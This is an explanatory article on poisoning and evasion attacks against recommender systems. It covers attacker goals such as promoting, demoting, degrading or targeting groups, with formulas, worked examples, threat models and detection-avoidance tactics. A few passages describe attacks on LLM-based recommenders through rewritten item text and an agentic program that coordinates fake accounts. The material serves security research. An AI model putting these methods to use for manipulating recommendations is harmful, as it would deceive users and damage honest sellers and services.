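# Attack Goals in Recommender Systems: Rank, Exposure and Group Harm Instead of Misclassification

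## What a recommender system does and what misclassification means

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill the feed. Being recommended brings sales or readers, so some people try to rig the suggestions. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these and other deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. Much of the field developed around classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photo or "spam" to an email. Someone who attacks a classifier wants it to assign a wrong label, which is called misclassification, but this is usually not the goal of someone who attacks a recommender.

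### From ratings and clicks to a list

A recommender starts from a record of what people did with which items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, distinguish two kinds of record. Explicit ratings are opinions that users state, such as stars on Netflix or a thumbs-up on the TiVo video recorder. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a service infers opinions, such as purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. Explicit ratings are easier to interpret but scarce, since each user rates only a small fraction of the catalogue. Implicit feedback accumulates without effort from users, but clicks and purchases supply only positive observations, as Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *BPR*. If a customer has never bought a certain kettle, the log doesn't show whether they dislike it or might buy it next month.

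The recommender uses this record to compute a score for each user and item, which predicts how much the user will like the item or how likely they are to choose it. It sorts the items by score and shows the user the first K, perhaps ten, which are called the top-K list. *Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021), a survey of one family of recommenders, treats predicting ratings and choosing the list as two separate problems with separate measures of quality. An error of half a star always counts against a rating predictor, but it may not affect the quality of the list if the same ten items still rank highest.

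Most experiments on attacks use one of two designs, or a descendant of one. The older design, nearest neighbours, predicts a user's rating of an item by finding people with similar past ratings who have rated that item, then averaging their ratings, with more weight given to the more similar people. In an example from the same survey, Eric has not seen *Titanic*. Lucy hated *The Matrix* and loved *Forrest Gump*, as Eric did, so her similarity to Eric is 0.75, while Diane's is 0.15. Lucy gave *Titanic* 5 stars and Diane gave it 3. Eric's predicted rating is (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 3) / (0.75 + 0.15), or about 4.67. An item-based version of the method compares items instead of people, and uses Eric's own ratings of films that audiences tend to rate the way they rate *Titanic*.

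Matrix factorisation, the other design, assigns every user and every item a short row of numbers, called a vector. To predict a score, it multiplies the matching entries of the user's and item's vectors and adds up the results. Koren and colleagues describe vectors of perhaps 20 to 100 entries, some of which track recognisable qualities, such as how serious or escapist a film is. Training adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are close to the recorded ratings, usually with corrections for generous users and well-liked films. For example, if films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that and Joe rates 0.3 below it, the estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before accounting for his particular tastes. Clicks provide no star ratings to match, so Rendle and colleagues train on pairs of items, adjusting the vectors so that an item the user chose scores above one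 the user did not choose. This training depends only on the difference between the two scores.

These methods are old but have held up well. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, re-examined a well-known proposal to replace the simple product with a neural network. For each user, they hid one item the user had chosen, mixed it with 100 random ones, and checked whether the recommender ranked it in the top ten. On a standard set of film ratings, well-tuned matrix factorisation did this for 72.9% of users, against 70.9% for the neural alternative. This measure is called the hit ratio, a term attack researchers also use for the share of genuine users whose top-K list contains the attacker's target item. Attack research also uses the same models. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) still includes the pairwise method among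 its test cases, alongside newer models that treat users and items as a network.

### The misclassification goal

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. The attacker's problem is easy to write down. Let x be the input (for a picture, its pixel values), y its true label and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a change d such that

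f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and e is a limit low enough that a person would not notice the change. The altered input x + d is called an adversarial example. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) also gives a stricter version, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and needs f(x + d) to equal it.

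Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image network's answer with a limit of only e = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They explained that small changes add up. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can shift every input by e in the direction that pushes the sum the desired way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum moves by e × m × n, which can be large for an image because n is large. With a limit of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the same method gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%.

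Adversarial attacks are still typically described as causing misclassification. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the example of a panda given the wrong animal name, and the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change.

### Why the formula does not fit a recommender

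The formula makes four assumptions that don't hold for a list of recommendations: the attacker alters one input, that input has one correct label, the classifier labels it without regard to any other input, and the attack either works or doesn't.

In matrix factorisation, every user's predicted score for an item draws on the same item vector, so a change to that vector shifts the item's scores across the whole user base. Deldjoo and colleagues note that this interdependence makes a prediction harder to move, because it rests on many people's data, but also lets an attack on one user spread to that user's neighbours. The attacker also has to find one change that works for many users at once. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) measured how much harder that is in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, though they tested a system that ranks images by similarity to a query image, not a recommender.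 They altered pictures of handwritten digits to make them rank higher, letting each pixel move by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. When they tuned the change to a single query, the picture climbed on average from halfway down the ranking to 2.1% of the way down. When one change had to work for ten queries at once, the picture reached only 17.9%.

A recommendation list also has no correct label. A predicted rating can be checked if Eric later watches *Titanic* and rates it, but there is no correct list of ten items out of ten thousand to compare against. Researchers instead hide some of the items a user chose and count how many the list recovers, though a list that misses them may please the user just as well. If an attacker gets a mediocre blender into tenth place, it is hard to say that the recommender has made a mistake in the way an image classifier does when it labels a panda a gibbon.

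An item's rank depends on every other candidate, unlike a photo's label, which does not depend on the other photos a classifier has seen. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks built for classifiers do not suit ranking. Suppose K is 3 and a user's top three items score 4.6, 4.4 and 4.1. An attacker who raises a rival item from 4.0 to 4.2 puts it on the list and pushes the 4.1 item off without changing that item's score. Raising an item from 2.0 to 3.9 is a much larger change, but it leaves the item off the list. Honest producers also compete for places. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron and Krauth, 2022) models creators who adapt their work to win a share of a finite pool of attention, and it is not always clear when adapting becomes attacking. Some attackers may want only to change the order among a few chosen items, for example to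 rank ahead of a particular competitor. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) deals with this case.

Finally, an attack can succeed by degrees. An item can reach 2% of users' lists or 40% of them, and it can sit in first place or tenth. Exposure is the usual term for how much an item is seen across all users, and it gives more weight to places near the top of a list. Under the weighting in *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023), tenth place counts for about 29% as much as first. In the digit experiment, for a single query, a limit of 0.01 moved the picture from 50% of the way down the ranking to 44.6%, and a limit of 0.1 moved it to 12.7%. There is no obvious point at which such an attack counts as successful.

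Deldjoo and colleagues observe that the pairwise training method amounts to classifying pairs of items by whether a user prefers item i to item j. Each flipped pair is then a misclassification. The attack on image ranking works similarly. It writes the desired order as a set of inequalities and searches for a change that satisfies as many as possible. Methods for attacking classifiers therefore carry over to ranking, at least where the attacker can make small continuous changes, but the goal of misclassification does not. An attacker could flip thousands of pairs far down the ranking, where no user looks, while the few pairs around the K-th place decide whether anyone sees the item.

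### What attackers want instead

An attacker's most modest goal is to raise an item's predicted score. A higher score is useful in itself if the service shows scores to users, and otherwise it is a step towards getting the item onto the recommendation list. Promotion, which older papers call a push attack, means getting a target item recommended more. Demotion, once known as a nuke attack, means getting an item recommended less. Degradation means making recommendations worse, for everyone or for a chosen group of users.

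Sellers may want to promote their own products or demote a rival's. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes both goals mainly to individual vendors. It attributes attacks that degrade the system's recommendations to competing platforms, which gain when users grow dissatisfied. It also warns that altered headlines or pictures could steer misinformation to particular groups of news readers. This would suit a political campaign that wants one set of voters to see a story and doesn't care what everyone else sees. *Spattack* (2025) describes attacks that promote a specific item as typically stealthier and more harmful in practice, because they can bias what people see without anyone noticing.

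*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes earlier attacks as aiming to promote or demote items, which are also sellers' goals, and sets out to attack the fairness of the recommendations instead. Promotion attacks have also become more selective. In *AlignPoison* (2026), the attacker picks a target item and a trigger item, and tries to get the target recommended in response to the trigger.

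### Fake profiles, poisoning and evasion

The classic tool is the fake profile, an account that the attacker controls, together with the ratings or clicks the attacker has given it. Eric's example shows how little it can take. Suppose an attacker opens an account and copies Lucy's tastes closely enough to earn the same similarity to Eric, 0.75, but gives *Titanic* 1 star. If the recommender now averages over all three neighbours, Eric's predicted rating is (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) / (0.75 + 0.15 + 0.75), which is exactly 3. It has dropped by 1.67 stars, and the attacker never touched Eric's data or Lucy's. The same account will drag down the prediction for other people who share Eric's tastes. The average of such changes over users is the prediction shift. (Real services have far more than two genuine neighbours to draw on, so one account would rarely do this much.)

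Fake profiles are a form of poisoning, which covers any attack that changes the data a model learns from. A nearest-neighbour recommender uses the stored ratings directly, so false ones can take effect as soon as it looks up neighbours again. A matrix factorisation model learns from them when it is next trained. Evasion leaves the training data alone and changes the input to a trained model, as the panda attack does. Recommenders that use an item's picture or description are vulnerable to evasion. *Band Together* (2026) considers an attacker who subtly alters the numbers that such a recommender derives from an item's image and text, to get the item into as many users' top-K lists as possible.

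Poisoning with fake profiles also requires a different measure of a small attack. A pixel can change by 0.007, but Deldjoo and colleagues point out that adding a small amount to a user's ID number just gives a different user. Limits on the number of fake accounts and on actions per account therefore replace the limit e. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* lets each fake user interact with no more items than the average real user does, and *AlignPoison* caps the share of the training data that the attacker may supply.

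## Writing the attacker's goals as formulas

Early attackers built fake profiles by rule of thumb, for example by giving the target item the highest rating and random other items average ratings. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that a method designed for one goal is hard to reuse for another. Newer attackers write the goal as a formula and have a computer search for the profiles that maximise it. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, used one search procedure for many goals, from lowering one user's score for one film to raising the prediction error for a whole group of films, changing little except the formula. The choice of formula matters because two formulas that both seem to describe promotion can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders.

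### Score, hit ratio and exposure

Suppose a service has n genuine users, and write s(u, t) for user u's predicted score for the target item t. The simplest goal for promotion is the total predicted score:

Total(t) = Σ s(u, t), summed over genuine users u

The change in this total, divided by n, is the prediction shift. Attackers often leave out users who have already rated the item, since the recommender will not normally suggest it to them. A rise from 1 star to 2 adds as much to the total as a rise from 4 to 5, although only the second is likely to put the item on anyone's list.

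Hit ratio counts lists instead. Let in(u, t) be 1 if the item is on user u's top-K list and 0 if it is not. Then

HR(t) = (1/n) × Σ in(u, t)

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses this goal. The item's score now matters only for whether it puts the item in the top K, and first place counts the same as K-th.

Exposure takes the place into account. The formula comes from research on fairness towards the people whose goods or job applications a system ranks. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TFROM*, define it as

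Exposure(t) = Σ in(u, t) / log2(1 + rank(u, t))

An item scores 1 in first place, 0.631 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.289 in tenth, and 0 if it is off the list. Moving an item from tenth place to first on one user's list therefore adds 0.711, more than the 0.578 from getting it into tenth place on two new lists. Hit ratio would rise only in the second case.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the same discount to show that a small difference in score can produce a large difference in exposure. They imagine three male job applicants whose relevance to employers is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three female applicants at 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A system that sorts by relevance puts the men in the top three places. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity,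 since a very small push where scores are close together moves an item past several competitors. The discount is a convention. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that people largely ignore even the fifth item, yet their formula gives fifth place 39% of the weight of first.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommender has four items, A, B, C and the attacker's target T, and three users who have not tried any of them. Each user sees a list of two items. To compare these goals with misclassification, suppose also that the recommender labels an item "liked" if its predicted score is at least 4.0.

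| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A 4.6 | B 4.4 | C 3.9 | T 2.0 |
| User 2 | A 4.5 | C 4.3 | T 4.2 | B 3.8 |
| User 3 | B 4.7 | A 4.2 | T 4.05 | C 4.0 |

T starts on nobody's list. Attack P raises T's score for user 1 by 2.0, to 4.0. Attack Q raises T's scores for users 2 and 3 by 0.25 each, to 4.45 and 4.30.

P raises the total score by 2.0, a mean shift of 0.67. It also flips a label, because T now counts as an item user 1 likes. But A and B still score 4.6 and 4.4 for that user, so T only moves from fourth place to third and the list doesn't change. The hit ratio and T's exposure both stay at zero.

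Q raises the total by only 0.5, a mean shift of 0.17, and flips no label, since T already scored above 4.0 for users 2 and 3. But T enters two of the three lists, taking second place from C for user 2 and from A for user 3. Its hit ratio rises from 0 to 2/3, and its exposure rises from 0 to 2 × 0.631, or about 1.26. P scores higher than Q on both mean shift and misclassification, although it leaves every user's list unchanged.

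The exposure figure depends on giving no weight to places below the end of the list. T was already third for users 2 and 3. If third place counted for 0.5, Q would gain only 2 × (0.631 − 0.5), or about 0.26. The cut-off makes sense here because each user sees exactly two items, but it would make less sense for a feed that users can keep scrolling.

Other items lose the exposure that T gains, because the total exposure of each list of two is 1 + 0.631 however the recommender fills it. Under Q, the exposure of A falls from 2.63 to 2, and C, which was on only one list, loses all its exposure.

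### Demotion

To demote an item, an attacker minimises the same quantities. Christakopoulou and Banerjee start with the item's average predicted score over all genuine users who have not rated it. They then argue that only users with high predicted scores matter, because most users would never have seen the item anyway and lowering its predicted score for them achieves nothing. In the example, an attacker who wants to stop C from being recommended needs to change the result only for user 2.

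An attacker promoting an item therefore looks for users for whom it ranks just below the list's cutoff, while an attacker demoting it looks for users who already have it on their list. A popular product may be on many users' lists but just below the cutoff for only a few.

Attack Q removed C from its only list without changing C's score, so an attacker can also demote an item by promoting others. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) calls demotion equivalent, in a sense, to promotion, and mainly studies promotion for that reason. The equivalence holds for hit ratio and exposure but not for predicted score. If the service displays scores, user 2 will still see 4.3 beside C. Demoting an item this way can also require promoting many others. To push an item from place r off a list of K, the attacker has to lift K + 1 − r other items over it. On a list of ten, that means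 one item if the target is tenth but ten if it is first, and the items to lift may differ between users.

### Degradation, and attacks that leave little trace

An attacker who wants to harm the whole service has no target item. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, calls such attacks untargeted and says they aim to make users' experience worse and cause the provider financial losses. To write that aim as a formula, the attacker has to define "worse".

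Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, give an answer as part of a set of three goals, which they call utilities. With s(u, i) for the predicted scores of a model trained on clean data and s′(u, i) for those after the attack, the first two are

Availability = Σ (s′(u, i) − s(u, i))², summed over all pairs of user and item without a rating

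Integrity = Σ w(i) × s′(u, i), summed over all genuine users and the items the attacker cares about

The availability goal is degradation. The integrity goal covers both promotion and demotion, because the attacker can give item i a positive weight w(i) to promote it or a negative weight to demote it. For a single item with weight 1, the integrity goal is that item's total predicted score.

Li and colleagues describe the availability attacker as wanting to maximise the system's error, but their formula measures how far predictions move from those of the clean model. It leaves out the true ratings for a practical reason: nobody knows how a user would rate a film they haven't seen. Any large change therefore counts as damage. Suppose the clean model predicts 4 stars for a film, the attacked model predicts 3, and the user would give it 3. The attack has corrected an error, but the formula counts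 the change towards the attacker's goal.

The formula also doesn't measure changes to users' lists. An attacker who adds half a star to every prediction scores very high on availability without changing any user's ranking. In the worked example, P scores 4 (2.0²) and changes no list, while Q scores 0.125 (2 × 0.25²) and changes two. An alternative is to compare predictions with real ratings that the recommender never trained on. Christakopoulou and Banerjee do this for some of their goals, but the attacker must then know those ratings, which they concede may not be realistic.

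The third utility combines the other two:

Hybrid = m1 × Availability + m2 × Integrity

When m1 = 1 and m2 = −1, the attacker wants to cause general disruption and lower the score of a positively weighted item. When m1 is negative and m2 is positive, the attacker gains from a higher score for the item and is penalised for every other prediction that changes. The search therefore favours attacks that promote the item and leave the rest of the system roughly as it was, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

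A promoter has good reason to keep the recommendations accurate. According to *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024), a marked fall in their quality may lead the service to detect the attack, and only an accurate recommender can put the promoted item before a large audience.

The penalty can reverse the order of the two attacks in the example. Set w(T) = 1, m1 = −1 and m2 = 1. P gains 2.0 on integrity but loses 4.0 on availability, which makes it worse than not attacking. Q gains 0.5 and loses 0.125, for a net gain of 0.375. Because the availability term squares each change, it penalizes one large change more than several small ones. The term also includes the target's own scores, so it penalizes the change the attacker wants. Leaving T out of the penalty would bring the formula closer to the stated aim, and P would again rank above Q.

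Even when an attack leaves predictions undisturbed, its fake accounts may still look odd, and Li and colleagues deal with this kind of stealth separately. They draw fake ratings from a probability distribution that favours both values near each item's usual rating and a high value of the attacker's goal. A parameter, β, sets the balance between the two, and a small β makes the profiles look ordinary but less effective.

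### Harm to one group

To harm a chosen group G and leave everyone else alone, an attacker needs a formula with a term for each. Let q(u) be some measure of how good user u's recommendations are before the attack, such as the share of hidden purchases that the list recovers, and q′(u) the same measure afterwards. One way to write the goal is

Harm(G) = average of (q(u) − q′(u)) for users in G − c × average of |q(u) − q′(u)| for users outside G

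The constant c sets how heavily the formula penalizes changes for outsiders. With c = 0, an attack that ruined the service for everybody would count as a complete success. The formula uses the absolute value because the attacker wants outsiders' recommendations to stay the same, and a sudden improvement might also attract attention. If the goal rewarded only a wider gap between the groups, an attacker could meet it by making things better for everyone outside G.

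*Spattack* has a formula of this shape for promotion. Its target group is everyone who has interacted with all the items on a list that the attacker draws up, for instance medications and canes to pick out older people. The score for an attack is

g × (share of the target group reached) + (1 − g) × (1 − share of other users reached)

where g is between 0 and 1. Suppose g is 0.5. An attack that puts the item on the lists of 60% of the target group and 10% of other users scores 0.75. One that reaches every user of the service scores 0.5, exactly what the attacker would get for reaching nobody. (The paper's name for the share reached is "exposure ratio", but it gives no extra weight to higher places, so in the terms used here it is a hit ratio among users who have not yet interacted with the item.) To adapt the formula to degradation, one would put lost quality in the first term and any change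 in quality in the second.

The two terms conflict because tastes overlap. For example, some older users buy few medicines and some young users buy many. *Spattack* reports that earlier attacks, which were designed to reach everyone, reach more of both groups as they control more accounts.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee also reverse the group formulas, using fake users to narrow the difference between a recommender's prediction errors for men and for women. The mathematics therefore applies even when the attacker doesn't intend harm.

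### Smooth stand-ins for hit ratio

Hit ratio is the natural goal for many promoters, but it is awkward to maximise. If T's score for user 1 in the example rises gradually from 2.0, the hit ratio doesn't change until T passes 4.4, the score of B, and then it jumps by a third. The usual way to maximise a formula is to work out its slope and take a small step uphill, but that rarely works here because the slope is zero almost everywhere.

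The ratings cause a second difficulty. Fang and colleagues limit how many items each fake user can rate and require whole-number ratings, so the attacker must choose from a finite but enormous set of combinations. They note that this is an integer programming problem and NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They let the ratings take any value during the search and round them at the end. They and others also replace the hit ratio with a formula that changes smoothly.

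Fang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss, which compares the target with each item on a user's list:

Loss = Σ g(s(u, i) − s(u, t)), summed over users u and the items i on their lists, with g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b))

Each term is close to 1 if the listed item is well ahead of the target, 0.5 if they are level and close to 0 if the target is well ahead. For one user, the sum is a soft count of the listed items that still beat the target, and the attacker tries to make it small. The loss falls when the target overtakes any item on the list, including the first. Hit ratio doesn't increase as the target climbs further up the list, so in this respect the loss is closer to exposure. The width b sets how sharply each term changes between 1 and 0.

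Tang and colleagues give softmax cross-entropy as an example of a goal. It first converts a user's scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(u, t) = e^s(u, t) / Σ e^s(u, i), with the sum over all items i

The loss is then the sum of −log p(u, t) over genuine users. It falls as the target's score rises relative to the whole catalogue, and it does not depend on K. The slope with respect to the target's score for user u has magnitude 1 − p(u, t), so it is steepest for the users who are furthest from seeing the item, who are often the hardest for an attacker to reach.

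The attacker in *Band Together* uses the gap to the K-th item, which is s(u, t) minus the score of the item in K-th place. It passes each user's gap through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the same as g with b = 1) and averages the results over the users it wants to reach. The sigmoid is steepest where the gap is zero, so the attacker gains most by raising the item's score for users who have it at the edge of their list. Raising it further within the list soon adds little, which makes this formula the closest of the three to hit ratio. The two still differ, since in the example the formula gives 0.34 before any attack, when T is on no list and the hit ratio is 0. *Band Together* optimises this formula but evaluates the finished attack by hit ratio.

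An earlier formula by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, also uses the gap between the target's score and that of the last item on the list. Unlike the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends, this formula levels off only for users who are far from seeing the target. Once the target is on the list, the formula rises linearly with the gap, so an attacker can keep increasing its value by raising the target's score for a user who already has it in first place.

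Attacks P and Q show how much the three stand-ins can differ from hit ratio. The figures below measure improvement from the attacker's point of view. They compare T with the two items on each user's original list, or with all four items for softmax.

| Stand-in | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, b = 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, b = 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.44 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 1.82 | 0.38 |
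| Sigmoid of the gap | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid of the gap divided by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

With b = 1, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss ranks P higher, even though P gets T onto no list. A width of 1 is so large on a scale of stars that closing most of a gap of 2.4 lowers the loss more than crossing two small gaps. With b = 0.1 the ranking reverses, and the sigmoid behaves the same way. Softmax cross-entropy still ranks P higher, by 20.0 to 4.6, even if all the scores are first divided by 0.1, because the logarithm rewards progress with user 1 no matter how unlikely T is to reach that user's list.

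An attacker can't make the curve as sharp as possible, because a very sharp curve is nearly a step, and its slope vanishes again for users whose scores for the target item aren't already near the cutoff. The right width also depends on the recommender, since some models score items on a star scale and others don't. A poor hit ratio in a simulated attack may therefore mean that the recommender is robust, or that the attacker optimized the wrong objective.

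### A problem with two levels

In the example, the attacker adds 0.25 to a score as if the scores were open to editing. An attacker who uses fake profiles controls only the data, and the recommender turns the data into scores. Tang and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let X be the genuine data, F the fake data and θ the numbers that training adjusts, such as the vectors in matrix factorisation. The attacker solves

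choose F to maximise Goal(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises Loss(X, θ) + Loss(F, θ)

The steps run in order. The attacker proposes some fake profiles. The recommender trains on the genuine and fake data together, with no way of telling one from the other, and arrives at θ*. The attacker then computes the goal from the new predictions, revises the profiles and starts again. (In practice the rehearsal usually takes place on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains at home to stand in for the real one.)

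The goal includes only genuine users, although the recommender is trained on the fake accounts too. Fake accounts normally give the target item a high rating, so if the goal included them, the attacker could raise the total predicted score by opening more accounts, without making any customer more likely to see the item.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee describe the same arrangement as a game between an attacker and a recommender that does not account for attacks. Each player has its own loss function, and one can lower its loss without raising the other's. The recommender is trained to fit all its data, including the fake ratings, and may fit them very well, so a low training error does not show that an attack has failed.

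The attacker cannot try every possible F. If each fake user either clicks on an item or does not, ten fake users and 1,000 items allow 2^10,000 sets of fake data, and the attacker would have to retrain the model for each one. Practical attacks instead estimate how a small change to the fake data would change the goal's value after the recommender is retrained. Making this estimate is the hard part of the calculation.

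Evasion has only one level. Training has already finished, so θ stays fixed and the effect on every user's score follows directly.

Retraining also limits which score changes a poisoner can cause. A fake profile that raises T's score for users 2 and 3 will usually change T's score for user 1 too, as well as the scores of A, B and C, because the same model produces them all. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee tried to lower one film's score for every user who had not rated it, the fake accounts could not move all the scores in the same direction at once. A formula can describe any pattern of scores, but the attacker can achieve only those that some set of fake profiles will produce.

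## Threat models and provable limits

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. What an attacker can achieve depends on all of these, so every experiment and proof about attacks assumes a threat model. For example, a proof that ten fake accounts can't ruin a recommender doesn't cover an attacker who opens fifty, or one who opens none and rewrites a product title instead.

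### The parts of a threat model

Most attackers in the research literature open user accounts, which anyone can do, and fill them with ratings or clicks. Sellers can also attack without such accounts, through the titles, descriptions and pictures they supply for their own items. This method matters more for recommenders built on large language models, which read item text. *GuardAgent* (2026) describes fake-profile attacks as less effective or only partly applicable against such recommenders, and predicts that attackers will turn to item text and prompts.

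An attacker may also tamper with a genuine user's history. Tang and colleagues exclude this from their threat model because they consider breaking into accounts a problem for ordinary cybersecurity, but an attacker may be able to alter a history through the victim's browser without breaking into the account. Attackers can also interfere with federated training, in which each user's device keeps that user's history, works out how the model should change to fit it, and sends only the proposed change to a central server. Someone who controls a device can send any numbers, including ones that no set of ratings would produce. Wang and colleagues count both false data and interference with a model's training updates as poisoning.

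An attacker can poison the data before training or evade the model after it, but can also attack in rounds. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), a coordinating program directs a group of fake accounts and adjusts their behaviour based on the results. It probes the recommender, slows down when the service seems to be suppressing the accounts, and keeps some of them idle so that they don't all act together.

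Attackers may know everything about a recommender (all the ratings, the algorithm, its parameters) or only what any visitor can see. The attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses public popularity statistics and a surrogate model. It rewrites the target item's title to resemble those of popular and often-recommended items, then adds plausible fake histories in which the target appears alongside other items that help promote it.

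Li and colleagues define the attacker's budget by the number of fake users, the number of items each may rate, and the range each rating must stay within. The need to avoid detection limits the attacker further. Tang and colleagues note that fake profiles built by rule of thumb are so similar that standard methods detect them easily.

### Pixels and accounts

The limit on an adversarial picture is a distance, and some defences come with a guarantee in the same units. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, has the classifier label each one, and takes the most common label. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, gives the distance within which that label cannot change:

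radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Pixel changes cannot change the winning label if the square root of their summed squares is below this radius.

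This is hard to apply to fake profiles, where the attacker is limited by the number of accounts and ratings. The attacker leaves existing ratings unchanged and adds new rows to the table, so a fake row has no original that it must resemble. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) makes the related point that the noise used in smoothing suits pixels but not the discrete, meaningful features that a recommender takes as input.

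A poisoner can change a few rows of the rating matrix almost without restriction, whereas an attack on an image slightly changes almost every pixel. The number of fake accounts therefore doesn't fully describe the poisoner's budget. MovieLens-100k, a standard research dataset, holds about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, an average of 106 ratings each. Ten fake accounts that each rate an average number of films add about 1,060 ratings, roughly 1% of the genuine total. If each account rates every film, the same ten add 16,820 ratings, or about 17%.

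A cap on fake accounts represents the cost of opening and maintaining them and the risk of getting caught, whereas the cap on pixel changes depends on what a person would notice. Both the cost and the risk vary between services. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports an attack that increases a target's exposure when fake users make up as little as 0.05% of the user base. On a service with a million users, that would be 500 accounts, which might be cheap to create on one site and impossible on another. The experiments did not include the fraud detection that commercial services run.

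### What each goal requires

| Goal | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | How easily the service might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The target, and ideally what its audience likes | Fake profiles, or the item's own text and picture | Hard to notice: one place per list changes |
| Demotion of a rival | The rival, and ideally who already sees it | Negative signals, or substitutes that displace it | Hard to notice, though the rival may see sales fall |
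| Harm to a group | Who belongs to it, or which items mark its members | Profiles that influence the group more than other users | Overall averages may hide it |
| General degradation | Little about any particular user or item | Something that reaches most users | Easiest to notice: accuracy falls everywhere |

A seller who promotes an item by editing its listing needs to know almost nothing beyond the item itself. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that rewritten descriptions require very few resources and no inside knowledge of the model, and often work against several models at once. Fake profiles take more preparation, because the attacker has to know something about the intended audience's tastes, though a public list of bestsellers may be enough. The fake account changed Eric's predicted rating for *Titanic* because it had copied Lucy's tastes. A profile that rates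 only the target has no rating in common with someone who hasn't seen it, so a nearest-neighbour recommender has no basis for treating the two as similar.

An attacker who wants to demote a rival item on a site with star ratings can give it one star. Where the service records only clicks, pairwise training can treat the absence of a click as a negative signal. Suppose a fake user with vector p clicks on one item and ignores the rival. A training step on that pair subtracts a small multiple of p from the rival's vector. For a genuine user with vector q, the rival's score falls by the same multiple of p · q, the sum of the products of matching entries. The score therefore falls for users whose vectors point the same way as the fake user's and rises for users whose vectors point the opposite way. An attacker could make fake users click on what the rival's audience clicks on, except the rival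 itself. But training also lowers the scores of other items the fake user ignores, so the rival's score may fall without its rank falling. Promoting substitutes above the rival avoids this problem. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists both demotion and promotion among the uses of altered item text, but a seller can't normally edit a competitor's listing.

An attacker can target a group knowing only which items distinguish its members, such as canes and medications for older people. Sparing outsiders with overlapping tastes takes better information. An attack can also harm users unequally without targeting any group. For example, one user might have two genuine neighbours and another twenty, all equally similar and all giving an item 4 stars. Adding one equally similar fake neighbour who gives it 1 star lowers the first user's prediction to 3 but the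 second user's only to 3.86. People with unusual tastes may have few neighbours, so an attack on everybody may harm them most.

An attacker using fake profiles must affect many items to degrade recommendations generally, since spoiling the predictions for a few items leaves most lists intact. This requirement is weaker in federated training. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) reports that a few malicious devices can prevent a federated recommender from settling on a stable model, even when the server uses defences. The server combines the proposed changes item by item, and only some devices contribute to each item. A malicious device can therefore strongly influence the result for an obscure item, even when thousands of devices take part in training.

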